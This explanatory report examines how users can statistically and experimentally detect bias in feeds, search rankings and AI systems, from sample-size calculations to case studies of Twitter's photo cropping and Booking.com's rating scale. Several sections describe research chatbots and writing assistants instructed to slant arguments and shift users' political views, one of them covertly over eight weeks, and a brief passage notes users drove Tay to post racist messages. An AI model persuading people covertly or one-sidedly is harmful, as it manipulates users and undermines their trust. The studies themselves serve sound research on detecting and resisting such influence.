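The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the random variation of a single post, and 0.05 is the gap. Because the formula squares the gap, halving it quadruples the number of posts needed.

If a user has no benchmark and compares her feed with a friend's, the shares measured from both feeds contain random error. This doubles the variation, so she needs about 1,560 posts from each account.

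Bias is even harder to see when it affects rare content. Across all their test accounts, Morosini and colleagues found that toxic posts were 39% more common in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological feed, but this was an increase from only 3.9% of posts to about 5%. By the same method, a user would have to read and classify about 3,000 posts from each feed to detect the difference.

These totals assume that she knows every author's group. If her labels were as unreliable as the LinkedIn audit's race data, the 5-point gap would look like 2.2 points, and she would need about 4,000 posts instead of 780. She must also choose one question in advance, because someone who tests 20 separate suspicions about a fair feed has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

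The totals also assume that items are independent, meaning that knowing one post's group doesn't help her predict the next one's. Real feeds show the same authors repeatedly. If each author appears ten times, she needs about 780 authors, or 7,800 posts. Statisticians call this multiplier, here ten, the design effect. In the TikTok data it was about 180, because hourly readings of one video are nearly identical, so 173,050 readings carried only as much information as about 960 separate videos.

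Treating repeated readings from the same account as independent can produce large errors. When Ibrahim and Girmay treated every hourly reading this way, the gap in reach appeared so large that chance would produce it less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries. They then assigned accounts to sides at random, which left no real difference to find, but the same test still reported one 95% of the time. A test that compared whole accounts did so 4% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But only 31 accounts could be compared for videos about Trump, and 25 for videos about Israel and Palestine. With so few, the researchers could rule out only large differences, in which an account from one side would have greater reach than an account from the other about three times out of four, so they could have missed a smaller bias.

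### Counterfactual comparisons

A woman who counts enough posts may establish that her feed differs from a man's, but not that her gender is the reason. For that she needs a counterfactual comparison, which sets what the system showed her against what it would have shown the same person, behaving in the same way, if only her gender had been different. Morosini and colleagues write it as

difference = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

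Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its average. The signals s₁ and s₀ are two versions of what the platform can observe or infer, such as ages of 55 and 25. The person's way of behaving, π, is the same on both sides.

A user can rarely compare her results with those of someone who differs from her only in gender. A male friend also has different habits and years of different clicks. If she changes the gender on her own profile, as some LinkedIn users have done, the system keeps her history, and she is comparing this week's results with last week's, which may differ for other reasons. A new account has no history, so its results aren't comparable with hers either.

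Morosini and colleagues avoided this problem by creating groups of 80 accounts that shared the same character and instructions. Within each group, 20 accounts kept the original profile, and the others differed in age, location or the gender suggested by their name. Each account connected through an internet address that matched its assigned location. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each test account only once so that earlier viewing couldn't affect later recommendations.

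Averaged over all 14 characters on X, changing age, gender or location made little difference. Two of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. But the effects varied between characters. Of the 252 effects on individual characters, 26 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 13. The accounts were new, and the experiment began at an unusual time, the day of the presidential election. Still, if X's response to the same trait really differs this much from person to person, even a user who ran a perfect experiment on herself would learn little about how X treats others.

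### The case for secrecy

Platforms could remove some of these obstacles by disclosing more. The usual reasons for not doing so are gaming, privacy and trade secrets.

One argument for keeping ranking rules secret is that spammers would exploit any rule they could read. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) gives a similar reason for shadowbans, which platform owners use when they expect people to evade an open suspension. The worry is reasonable, but secrecy doesn't stop determined manipulators. In 2012, uploaders got their videos recommended through misleading thumbnails without needing YouTube's code. Spammers can also test a rule with hundreds of accounts, which an honest creator with one account can't do. Silence can also make moderation less effective. Grüning and Katsaros cite research on Facebook in which people whose comments the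 platform removed with a notice became less likely to post similar ones, while hiding comments without a notice had no such effect.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's feeds, which can reveal their health, politics or sexuality. It is a weaker reason to withhold totals for groups of users, because advertising platforms already give advertisers demographic breakdowns of the people who saw an ad. Race is a harder case, because Facebook doesn't report it to advertisers and a platform that wanted to measure racial bias might have to collect or guess more sensitive data.

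Companies also treat their algorithms, training data and logs as trade secrets because competitors could copy them. The 1984 disclosure order ended this secrecy for airline reservation systems, but a modern ranking model doesn't use a short list of criteria that a company could publish. Disclosure would therefore harm the company more, and users would learn less from it. Confidential inspection by a regulator would avoid most of the commercial risk, but users would have to trust the regulator.

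The law can also make secrecy less useful to a company. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of discrimination in Facebook's job ads, and that Meta had failed to refute it. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*…, an account by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute also found that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping.

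The gaming argument is the strongest of the three for hiding the details of spam detection. None of the three justifies withholding group totals, such as how much exposure men and women get, when the platform already has the data.

### Biases that anyone can reproduce

Most of these obstacles don't apply when a bias is large and the system gives nearly everyone the same output. The 2015 image results for "CEO" are the clearest example. Anyone could search for the word, and women's share of the images was so far below their share of actual CEOs that about 50 images would have been enough to detect the gap. People who disagreed about the right benchmark were still looking at the same evidence.

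A single output is sometimes enough to reveal bias. Shen and colleagues describe users who found that a search for a racial slur on Google Maps led to the White House while Barack Obama was president.

Users can make their own counterfactual comparisons when the whole input is a sentence they can edit. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the phrase was addressed to people from certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for some other countries. They could change only the country in each sentence, but nobody can isolate one factor this way in the years of clicks that shape a social feed.

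## Do people notice a biased ranking or answer when they are shown one?

Users of a real feed can't see what it would have shown someone else, which makes bias hard to notice. In an experiment, researchers can build a slanted list or chatbot, show it to people and ask what they saw. The share who report the slant ranges from none to about half, partly because researchers ask in different ways.

### Skewed search results about an election

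*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. The first four used Australia's 2010 election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because American participants would know little about either candidate. Participants read short biographies of both candidates, said who they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real search results, six to a page, that linked to copies of real web pages. Afterwards they said again who they would vote for.

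All participants could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In the second experiment, the researchers masked the skew by swapping the results in 4th and 27th place, so that one result on the first page supported the other candidate. In the third and fourth, they used a stronger mask, swapping the results in 3rd and 28th place. The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, with people who had not yet voted, and each ranking favoured one of the three main candidates.

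To measure whether people noticed bias, the researchers asked if anything about the rankings had "bothered" them and gave them space to explain. Participants counted as having noticed only if they ticked the box and wrote something that pointed to bias. The researchers avoided the word "bias" in the question because it might have prompted people to report some.

| Experiment | People | Noticed the skew | Increase in the favoured candidate's supporters | Same increase in percentage points |
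|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, no mask | 102 | 25% | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| 2. San Diego, light mask | 102 | 15% | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| 3. San Diego, stronger mask | 102 | 0% | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| 4. United States, stronger mask | 2,100 | 8.6% | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| 5. India | 2,150 | 0.5% | 10.6% | 3.6 |

In the fourth experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people who saw a skewed ranking supported the candidate it favoured before searching, and 961 did afterwards. The paper reports this as a 37.1% increase in supporters, which is a rise of 18.6 percentage points.

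People who noticed the skew still shifted towards the favoured candidate. In the fourth experiment, that candidate's support rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and by 36.3% among the 1,280 who didn't. In *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to the US Senate that reprints the 2015 paper, Epstein says that people who detect the bias tend to shift even further. The evidence for that is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the people who noticed runs from 32.4% to 57.6%, which includes the 36.3% for those who didn't. In India only ten people noticed, so their 33.3% increase amounts to one or two votes. People who noticed may also have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how many results they read.

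Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that asking people whether they were bothered probably missed some who saw the skew. Someone could notice that the top results all praised Gillard, conclude that she was the better candidate, and not be bothered.

### From a mock search engine to real elections

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, says that researchers have partly or fully replicated the effect many times. One replication, *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), involved 3,600 people in 39 countries and also tested whether changes to the search page could weaken the effect. The shift in the laboratory therefore seems real. But in an article for ProMarket, a blog on competition policy, Epstein went much further and wrote that Google had likely been determining the outcomes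 of more than 25% of the world's national elections.

The 2015 paper contains the basis for such an estimate. It calculates the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn in a two-candidate race:

margin = share of voters online × share of those who are undecided × increase in the favoured candidate's supporters

If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the increase is 25%, the margin is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%. Nearly a quarter of national elections have margins under 3%, so Epstein and Robertson conclude that biased rankings could affect a substantial number of them.

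Even if a ranking could flip a close election, showing that Google's did would take evidence from many countries that its results favoured the winner and that enough undecided voters saw them. In the ProMarket article, Epstein's only evidence that real search results had favoured a candidate came from one campaign. His team saved the results of 13,207 election-related searches before the 2016 American presidential vote and found a bias towards Hillary Clinton, who lost. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a Google spokesperson responded to the 2015 paper by saying that the company has an interest in unbiased results because its reputation depends on trust.

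The size of the shift is also uncertain. In the only experiment run during a live campaign, in India, the shift was 10.6%, which lowers the margin in the same example from 2% to 0.85%. Epstein and Robertson also report a higher Indian figure of 19.8%, but they get it by leaving out the 56 people who abandoned the favoured candidate after searching. They argue that a search company could avoid showing biased rankings to such people, but the company would have to identify them in advance. The researchers identified them by how they voted afterwards.

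Participants also voted immediately after a single search. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might not last, but speculate that repeated exposure would strengthen it. In a real campaign, however, voters also hear from rival candidates, news organisations and friends, and nobody pays them to research their choice on a single website.

### Racial skew in training pictures

People also have to spot a pattern across many items when they judge the pictures an AI system learned from. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 769 participants in total, in which people saw a prototype system for recognising facial expressions and pictures from its training data. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. The third had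 equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of pictures: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white faces, all Black faces, and a set in which race and expression were unrelated.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes experiments that each asked participants whether a system that read facial expressions treated every racial group equally. Most participants reported no bias. They generally began to suspect it only when they saw the system perform badly, for example by reading white people's expressions correctly and misreading Black people's. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

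A ranking seldom contains an obvious mistake. If a job board puts a qualified man above an equally qualified woman, everyone on the list could still do the job. People can reasonably judge a face classifier by its mistakes, since anyone can see the error when it labels a smiling person as sad.

Sundar was surprised that people missed a pattern that was "staring them in the face", but some of them may have noticed it and still answered the question wrong. To answer correctly, a participant had to notice that race and expression went together and infer that the system would therefore treat the groups differently. Someone who noticed the pattern but didn't know how training data affects a system would have been counted as missing the bias.

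### The Glasgow search workshops

Rezk and colleagues told people to look for problems, which gave them a better chance of noticing any. They held three participatory audits, in which the people affected by a system set the standards and judge it. The 21 participants, 17 of them under 35 and many students, met in groups of four, nine and eight at the University of Glasgow in late 2025. Each workshop lasted two and a half hours.

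Participants first practised by assessing TikTok against the EU's Digital Services Act. They then watched a Wikipedia search for "chemist", which returned biographies of people who varied little in gender or ethnicity. Before using the researchers' own search engine, they wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance came up most often, followed by lack of bias, accuracy and control over the ranking. Participants then did four tasks.

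In the first task, participants searched a copy of Wikipedia for "famous doctor" with a ranker that only matches keywords. They attributed the poor results to the tool's mechanical limits and did not see the results as deceptive or harmful.

The second task used the same query, but a neural model reordered the top 100 results by meaning. This list was mostly biographies, and participants found it much more credible. The researchers scored the keyword results at 0.09 and the neural results at 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. Participants still noticed that the doctors were mostly men and mostly European, a problem the score did not reflect. One note read, "All dead? All men?" They objected to who was on the list but did not question how the model had ranked it, and largely assumed the model was working as intended.

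In the third task, participants could switch between the two rankers, see each page's country, views and available languages, and filter by these details. Another control automatically evened out the representation of groups defined by these details. These features helped people recognise patterns of bias, but also made them ask where the pages came from and what standards the ranking used. Many felt that the controls came too late to fix the cause, and one compared filtering to "adding tape". Participants also wanted ways to report or contest a bad result.

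The fourth task was a search for a well-known medicine, again with the neural model. The researchers had artificially boosted an irrelevant page into the top five and showed only those five results, partly to make the page easier to find. Participants initially accepted the list, and one note called the results "quite relevant". They became suspicious of the page only after facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely at individual results. One participant wrote, "I thought AI would be wiser," after the researchers revealed the boost.

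Rezk and colleagues think participants were less critical in the fourth task because the model's good performance in the second had led them to trust it. That is plausible, but every group did the tasks in the same order, so fatigue or the change of topic could also explain it. The introduction may have mattered too. Participants had seen a list that lacked variety in its "chemist" search, and they later found another, but the introduction had no example of a page that someone had pushed up the ranking.

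### Slanted writing assistants and chatbots

A chatbot or writing assistant can also favour one view by choosing which arguments to offer. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers instructed to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant supported social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

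The researchers then asked whether the suggestions had been "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of people whose assistant shared their opinion said the suggestions were unbalanced. When the assistant disagreed with them, 30% said so, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Like the Black participants in the Penn State research, people noticed the slant more often when it went against them. This difference may be partly due to the study's design, because the researchers asked for people's original opinions only after the writing task. Someone the assistant had persuaded could count as having agreed with it all along.

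Mor Naaman of Cornell University and his colleagues found similar results with 2,582 people and more contentious issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, biased suggestions shifted people's views almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". That wording makes it hard to tell how many people noticed the bias, since someone who recognises a one-sided argument may still think it reasonable.

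People detected bias more often when researchers asked about it directly. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. They discussed little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage, and then played a mayor dividing a city's budget among four public services. On average, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved 5.5 percentage points of the budget into veterans' services and took 5.7 points out of education.

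When the researchers asked whether the chatbot was biased, 54% of the people who had used a biased one answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". That is hard to interpret without knowing how many users of the neutral chatbot said the same. If half of them did, most of the apparent detection would reflect general suspicion of AI. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the bias influenced people who detected it and people who didn't, although they warn that the sample may have been too small to find one.

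People may also accept a distortion they know about and dislike. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, with and without AI. Readers who saw the AI-assisted versions thought the writers were more opinionated and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions when the researchers pointed them out, but still preferred the AI-assisted text.

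### Eight weeks of covert argument

The tasks in all of these experiments guaranteed that people would see the biased material. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters used it for their own purposes for several weeks. For the last eight weeks, some used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only in passing and when the conversation offered a natural opening.

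The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which would be a shift of about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Other participants used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

People did notice something, since those who used the covert version rated the chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than people who used the ordinary one did, and 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else. These are average ratings, so they don't show how many individuals noticed the slant. The open argument was far more noticeable, raising the bias rating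 by 1.28 standard deviations and the persuasion rating by 1.55, but it still changed more minds than the covert version did.

The covert version had little effect partly because it seldom mentioned basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject did come up, the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Velez and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, by contrast, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can cause larger and larger shifts.

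This result weakens the case for applying laboratory figures to real elections, but the figures could still hold for search engines. A biased search ranking reaches everyone who searches for a candidate, whereas a chatbot's bias can appear only when a suitable topic comes up. The seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's algorithmic feed shifted some people's views in everyday use.

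### Does knowing about algorithms help?

Experience with search engines doesn't reliably help people notice bias. The American participants in Epstein and Robertson's fourth experiment averaged 15.3 searches a day, about twice as many as those in San Diego. With the same mask, 8.6% of them noticed the skew, compared with none in San Diego, and the researchers attributed this to their greater experience online. But only 0.5% of the Indian participants noticed, although they searched just as often and knew the candidates well. In the American experiment, the shift was smaller among participants who knew more about the candidates (19.3% compared with 38.7%), so knowledge of a subject may offer some protection even to people who don't notice the bias.

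The evidence on whether knowing about AI makes people less influenced by its bias is weak. Fisher and colleagues asked people whether they knew more about AI than the general population. Democrats who said they did were less influenced on topics that conservatives usually support, and there were weaker signs of the same pattern in two of the budget decisions. Participants judged their own knowledge, and those who said they knew more may also have differed from the others in education or confidence.

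A better test is to give some people information at random. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that had been instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can have motives other than accuracy and may select information to favour one side. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. Orchinik and Rand measured how far opinions moved, so their result doesn't show whether the warning helped anyone notice a slant.

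*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the work by Naaman's team, reports that warning people about possible bias in the writing suggestions, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence.

One possible reason for the difference is that people can tell when a chatbot is arguing with them, and a warning gives them a reason to resist. A writing assistant suggests words for their own essay, so there may be no obvious argument to resist. Nobody has tested this by giving chatbot users and writing assistant users the same warning about the same issue.

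*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from a biased AI. In the first two, telling people how often the AI was wrong, or just that it could be wrong, made them follow its biased advice less. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions, but it made them less likely to repeat its bias when they later worked alone.

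Direct experience may do more than a warning to teach people that the top result can be wrong. Epstein argued in his Senate testimony that people trust the top result because everyday searches for simple facts nearly always put the right answer there. In one experiment, his team put the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list. Politically biased search results then influenced the participants less.

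## How have users found biases that developers and experts missed?

One company's team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images. After the release, users pointed out that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Shen and colleagues use this case to explain why expert tests leave gaps. No amount of testing for gender and racial bias would have revealed an error about religion.

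For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams and surveyed 267 people who build machine-learning products. In the survey, 51% said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their team often found serious problems only after release, despite having run user studies. One engineer said a team learns it has been unfair when "someone raises hell online".

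The interviews suggest several reasons why developers miss biases. A researcher working on chatbots could recruit only eight or ten people at a time to test them, too few to represent everyone who would use the product. Teams also test for the familiar categories of gender and ethnicity when another difference matters more, such as whether the writer of an automatically marked essay is a native speaker. Sometimes nobody on the team has the necessary knowledge. Customers complained that one captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified those from others, and a developer said the team couldn't easily add the missing celebrities because nobody on it knew what they looked like.

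Tests before release also miss emergent bias. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours of its release, users had gotten it to post racist and misogynistic messages.

Holstein and colleagues sought interviewees whose products had been in the news for unfairness, so the interviews may overstate how often biases are discovered late. Users also never see the biases that a team fixes before release. The evidence therefore shows that users find some biases experts miss, but not that users find more biases than experts do.

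### Hotel scores that could not fall below 2.5

Guests on Booking.com, a hotel reservation site, found a bias while trying to leave bad reviews. They rated several aspects of their stay on a four-step scale, and the site averaged the results instead of letting them choose an overall score. According to *How Booking.com manipulates you* (2017), a blog post by a user, the four steps were worth 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points. A guest who chose the lowest step for everything expected a score of 0 or 1 and got 2.5.

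Spread evenly from 0 to 10, the four steps would have been worth 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. Booking.com's scale therefore added 2.5 points to the worst possible review, 1.7 to a review with the second-lowest mark throughout, 0.8 to one with the second-highest, and nothing to a perfect one. This made bad hotels look mediocre and reduced the lead good hotels had over them.

*Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three sites. One site, which Shen and colleagues identify as Booking.com, had ratings up to 37% higher than the others, with the largest difference for hotels of low to medium quality. Different sites may attract different guests, but this pattern is what the site's rating scale would produce. *Online travel review rating scales and effects on hotel scoring and competitiveness* reports a similar effect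 on Agoda, a travel site whose scale started at 2.

Eslami and colleagues also found 162 reviewers who had discovered the problem independently. Some tried different combinations of marks to work out how the site calculated the score. Some gave lower marks than they thought the hotel deserved, so that the total would match the score they wanted. Others warned readers in their reviews that the score was wrong, or wrote that they no longer trusted the site. Reviewers variously suspected that the site was flattering poor hotels on purpose, was too generous to every hotel, or had made a mistake. They could find the minimum score by experimenting, but they could not determine the company's motive that way.

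Unlike users of a social feed, these guests knew both the ratings they had entered and the score those ratings should have produced. Angry customers found the error. Satisfied guests would not have noticed it, because top marks throughout still produced a 10.

Booking.com later lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think this was probably an indirect result of the users' efforts, but the case got little publicity and the company may have had other reasons. In January 2025 the site began giving recent reviews more weight. In *The weight of a review*, Mellinas, Di Nolfo-Aiassa and Martin-Fuentes (2025) used 74,882 reviews of 100 Spanish hotels to work out that reviews from the last 12 months count for 85% of a hotel's score. That weighting isn't necessarily a bias, but a guest could not discover one like it by leaving a single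 review.

### Cropped photographs on Twitter

Twitter, now X, used to crop photographs automatically to fit the preview in the feed. A model scored points across the picture by how likely people were to look at them, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In effect, the software ranked the points and used only the top one. If two people stood far apart and one scored slightly higher, the preview showed that person and left out the other.

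In January 2019 a user noticed that Twitter's preview of a photograph of two women and two men cut off both women's heads but not the men's. Few people took up the complaint, and Twitter didn't change the software.

A second complaint began on 18 September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted on Twitter that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. His screenshot showed the two men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture so that they changed places, and the preview still showed only Madland.

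Other users then ran tests, often changing one thing at a time. One put Senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a very long image and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that the color of their ties explained the result, since McConnell's was red and Obama's was blue. The preview still showed McConnell in a new image with the ties swapped. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined the discussion to explain that the software did not use face recognition.

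The swaps ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for those two photographs, but a test of one pair of politicians is weak evidence of how the software treated Black and white people in general. Another user ran 92 trials with faces from a research collection, on a plain white background, and the software favoured Black faces.

Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. It apologised, and its researchers then did a much larger test. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, sorted photographs of celebrities into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs of photographs, joined each pair side by side and recorded which person had the highest-scoring point. Under equal treatment, each group would win about half the time. White women won against Black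 men 63.5% of the time, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Overall, the software favoured white people over Black people, as users had found, but it favoured women over men by a larger margin.

By the formula used earlier for counting posts in a feed, detecting a 63.5% preference takes about 108 independent pairs of photographs. The user ran 92 trials, slightly too few, and detecting the smaller gap between white and Black people would take many more pairs.

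The 92 trials may still have given the right answer for a white background. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining it to another, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank, so the rest of the picture affected a face's score. They suggest that contrast may explain this, though they haven't proved it. Light skin stands out against a dark background, which most of the celebrity photographs had, and dark skin stands out against a white one. They say this explanation would not excuse the disparity.

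They also examined the older complaint that the software cropped to women's bodies. In 100 tall photographs of women and 100 of men, the crop missed the head in at most three of each, usually because the model had selected a badge or the number on a sports shirt. This is evidence against a general tendency to focus on women's bodies. But each photograph showed only one person, so the test did not cover group photographs like the one in the 2019 complaint.

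Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using the model to crop pictures. They argued that equal rates for every group would not have solved the whole problem, because people would still have had no say in how the software presented them. In May 2021 Twitter removed automatic cropping for photographs in standard shapes and began showing users how a picture would look before they posted it. It also held a contest with prizes for finding further biases in the old software.

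### From noticing to remedy

Shen and colleagues call what these users did "everyday algorithm auditing" and divide it into four phases: initiation, raising awareness, hypothesising and testing, and remediation.

Initiation is the moment when somebody notices a problem during ordinary use. Madland noticed one on his own, whereas many Booking.com guests separately noticed the same problem, and business owners separately came to suspect the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews. Noticing depends partly on luck and partly on what the user already has in mind. Madland was already thinking about software that overlooks dark skin when he saw the preview.

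How easily users can raise awareness of a bias depends heavily on the platform. On Twitter, anyone could see a post and reply with a new test. Booking.com guests could only write in their hotel reviews, where other guests couldn't reply, so many people repeated the same experiment.

In the hypothesising and testing phase, users propose folk theories, their own explanations of how a system works, and look for evidence. A folk theory can be useful even if it is wrong, because testing it can rule out one explanation, as happened with the theory about red ties.

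A company, a court or a regulator can remedy a bias, and so can users, as hotel guests did when they lowered their marks to get the total they intended. A remedy can be incomplete. In 2020 Google announced it had fixed translations that assigned stereotyped genders to professions, but in 2021 users found the same problem in other languages.

An audit can skip phases or stop early. The 2019 complaint about women's heads and Madland's complaint involved the same software and came from people with similar numbers of followers, but hardly anyone tested the earlier one. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to racial bias by 2020, and that the tests with pairs of faces spread because they were easy to imitate. Both explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to choose between them.

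The phases come from a collection of 15 cases that had all attracted some attention. The researchers started with prominent cases they knew and found the rest by searching news and social media for words such as "algorithm" and "bias". They chose four to study in depth, partly because plenty of material about them was available. Complaints that nobody took up are mostly missing, so the collection can't show how often user audits succeed. Some of the "everyday users" were also experts. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, noticed that a search for her own name brought up an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record, and she went on to run a formal audit.

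### How participants divided the work

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, analysed 17,984 Twitter posts about four cases, including the cropping case. The second, ImageNet Roulette, was an art project that showed people the often offensive labels a computer-vision system gave their photographs. The third, Portrait AI, was an app that redrew photographs as old paintings and often made people of colour look white. In the fourth, some users said the Apple Card, a credit card, gave women lower limits than their husbands. The researchers sorted 1,800 posts by hand into five roles and trained software to classify the rest.

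| Role of the post | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesising (proposing a cause or a test) | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Evidence collection (sharing a result or experience) | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Amplification (passing on news and information) | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Contextualisation (linking the case to wider issues) | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
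| Escalation (reacting, usually with emotion) | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

In the cropping case, only about 1,700 of the 11,323 posts proposed an explanation or offered evidence. Most of the others expressed surprise or anger. The true share of evidence may be higher, because Li and colleagues classified only the text and could have counted a test picture posted with a swear word as a reaction. In the Portrait AI case, the share of evidence is overstated, because many people counted as supplying it had simply shared their portraits.

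In all four cases, most people posted only once. In the cropping case, fewer than 6% of the 10,160 participants posted more than once. The people who posted most were rarely the ones who reached the largest audience. In each of the three cases other than cropping, only one account was among both the ten that posted most and the ten that received the most likes and reposts.

Li and colleagues think the brief, emotional posts mattered because they helped attract journalists, who put pressure on companies. The Apple Card case suggests that anger isn't essential. Almost none of its posts were emotional, but well-known people such as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak took part, and New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. The regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. The Portrait AI case involved no celebrities and got little press coverage. The app's developer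 added an apology to its description, but had not fixed the problem by the time Li and colleagues wrote. Among these four cases, those that got more attention also led to more action, though the researchers had picked all four for their relatively high visibility.

### What people find when asked to look

Famous cases show little about how ordinary people search for bias. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) had 23 people search for bias under observation, then at home, and finally in groups.

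Each participant first had an interview of about an hour and searched Google Images while thinking aloud. The researchers chose some of the search topics, including a librarian, a wedding and a "thug", because they expected the results to be biased. Participants usually noticed the expected bias and often found others. For example, the researchers chose the wedding search because its results showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies, and some participants also noticed that disabled people were missing. Participants then made up their own searches.

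Participants' personal experience strongly influenced what they searched for and what they noticed. One who described herself as plus-size noticed that the results for "group of people" showed little variety in body size. Another, who studied computer science, searched for computer scientists and expected to see men. Second-hand experience also helped: one person searched for "maid" after seeing *The Help*, a film about Black domestic workers, and another tried "gamer" because her partner played video games. Users have this advantage over a small team of developers only if they are a varied group. None of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative, and there were half as many men as women, so some kinds of bias may have been missed because nobody was looking for them.

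For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible bias on any website or app. Twenty-two of them submitted 160 reports, each with a screenshot and an explanation. They came across 74 of the examples in ordinary use and found the other 86 by deliberately searching. The researchers paid $5 a report, up to $30, which may have encouraged people to report more. Only 84 of the reports gave any indication that an algorithm was involved, and nobody tested whether the suspected biases were real.

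Participants also disagreed about what they saw. After searching for "beautiful woman", one said every race was represented, while another saw no variety in skin tone. They also disagreed about whether results should match real proportions or show more variety, as in the dispute over pictures of CEOs.

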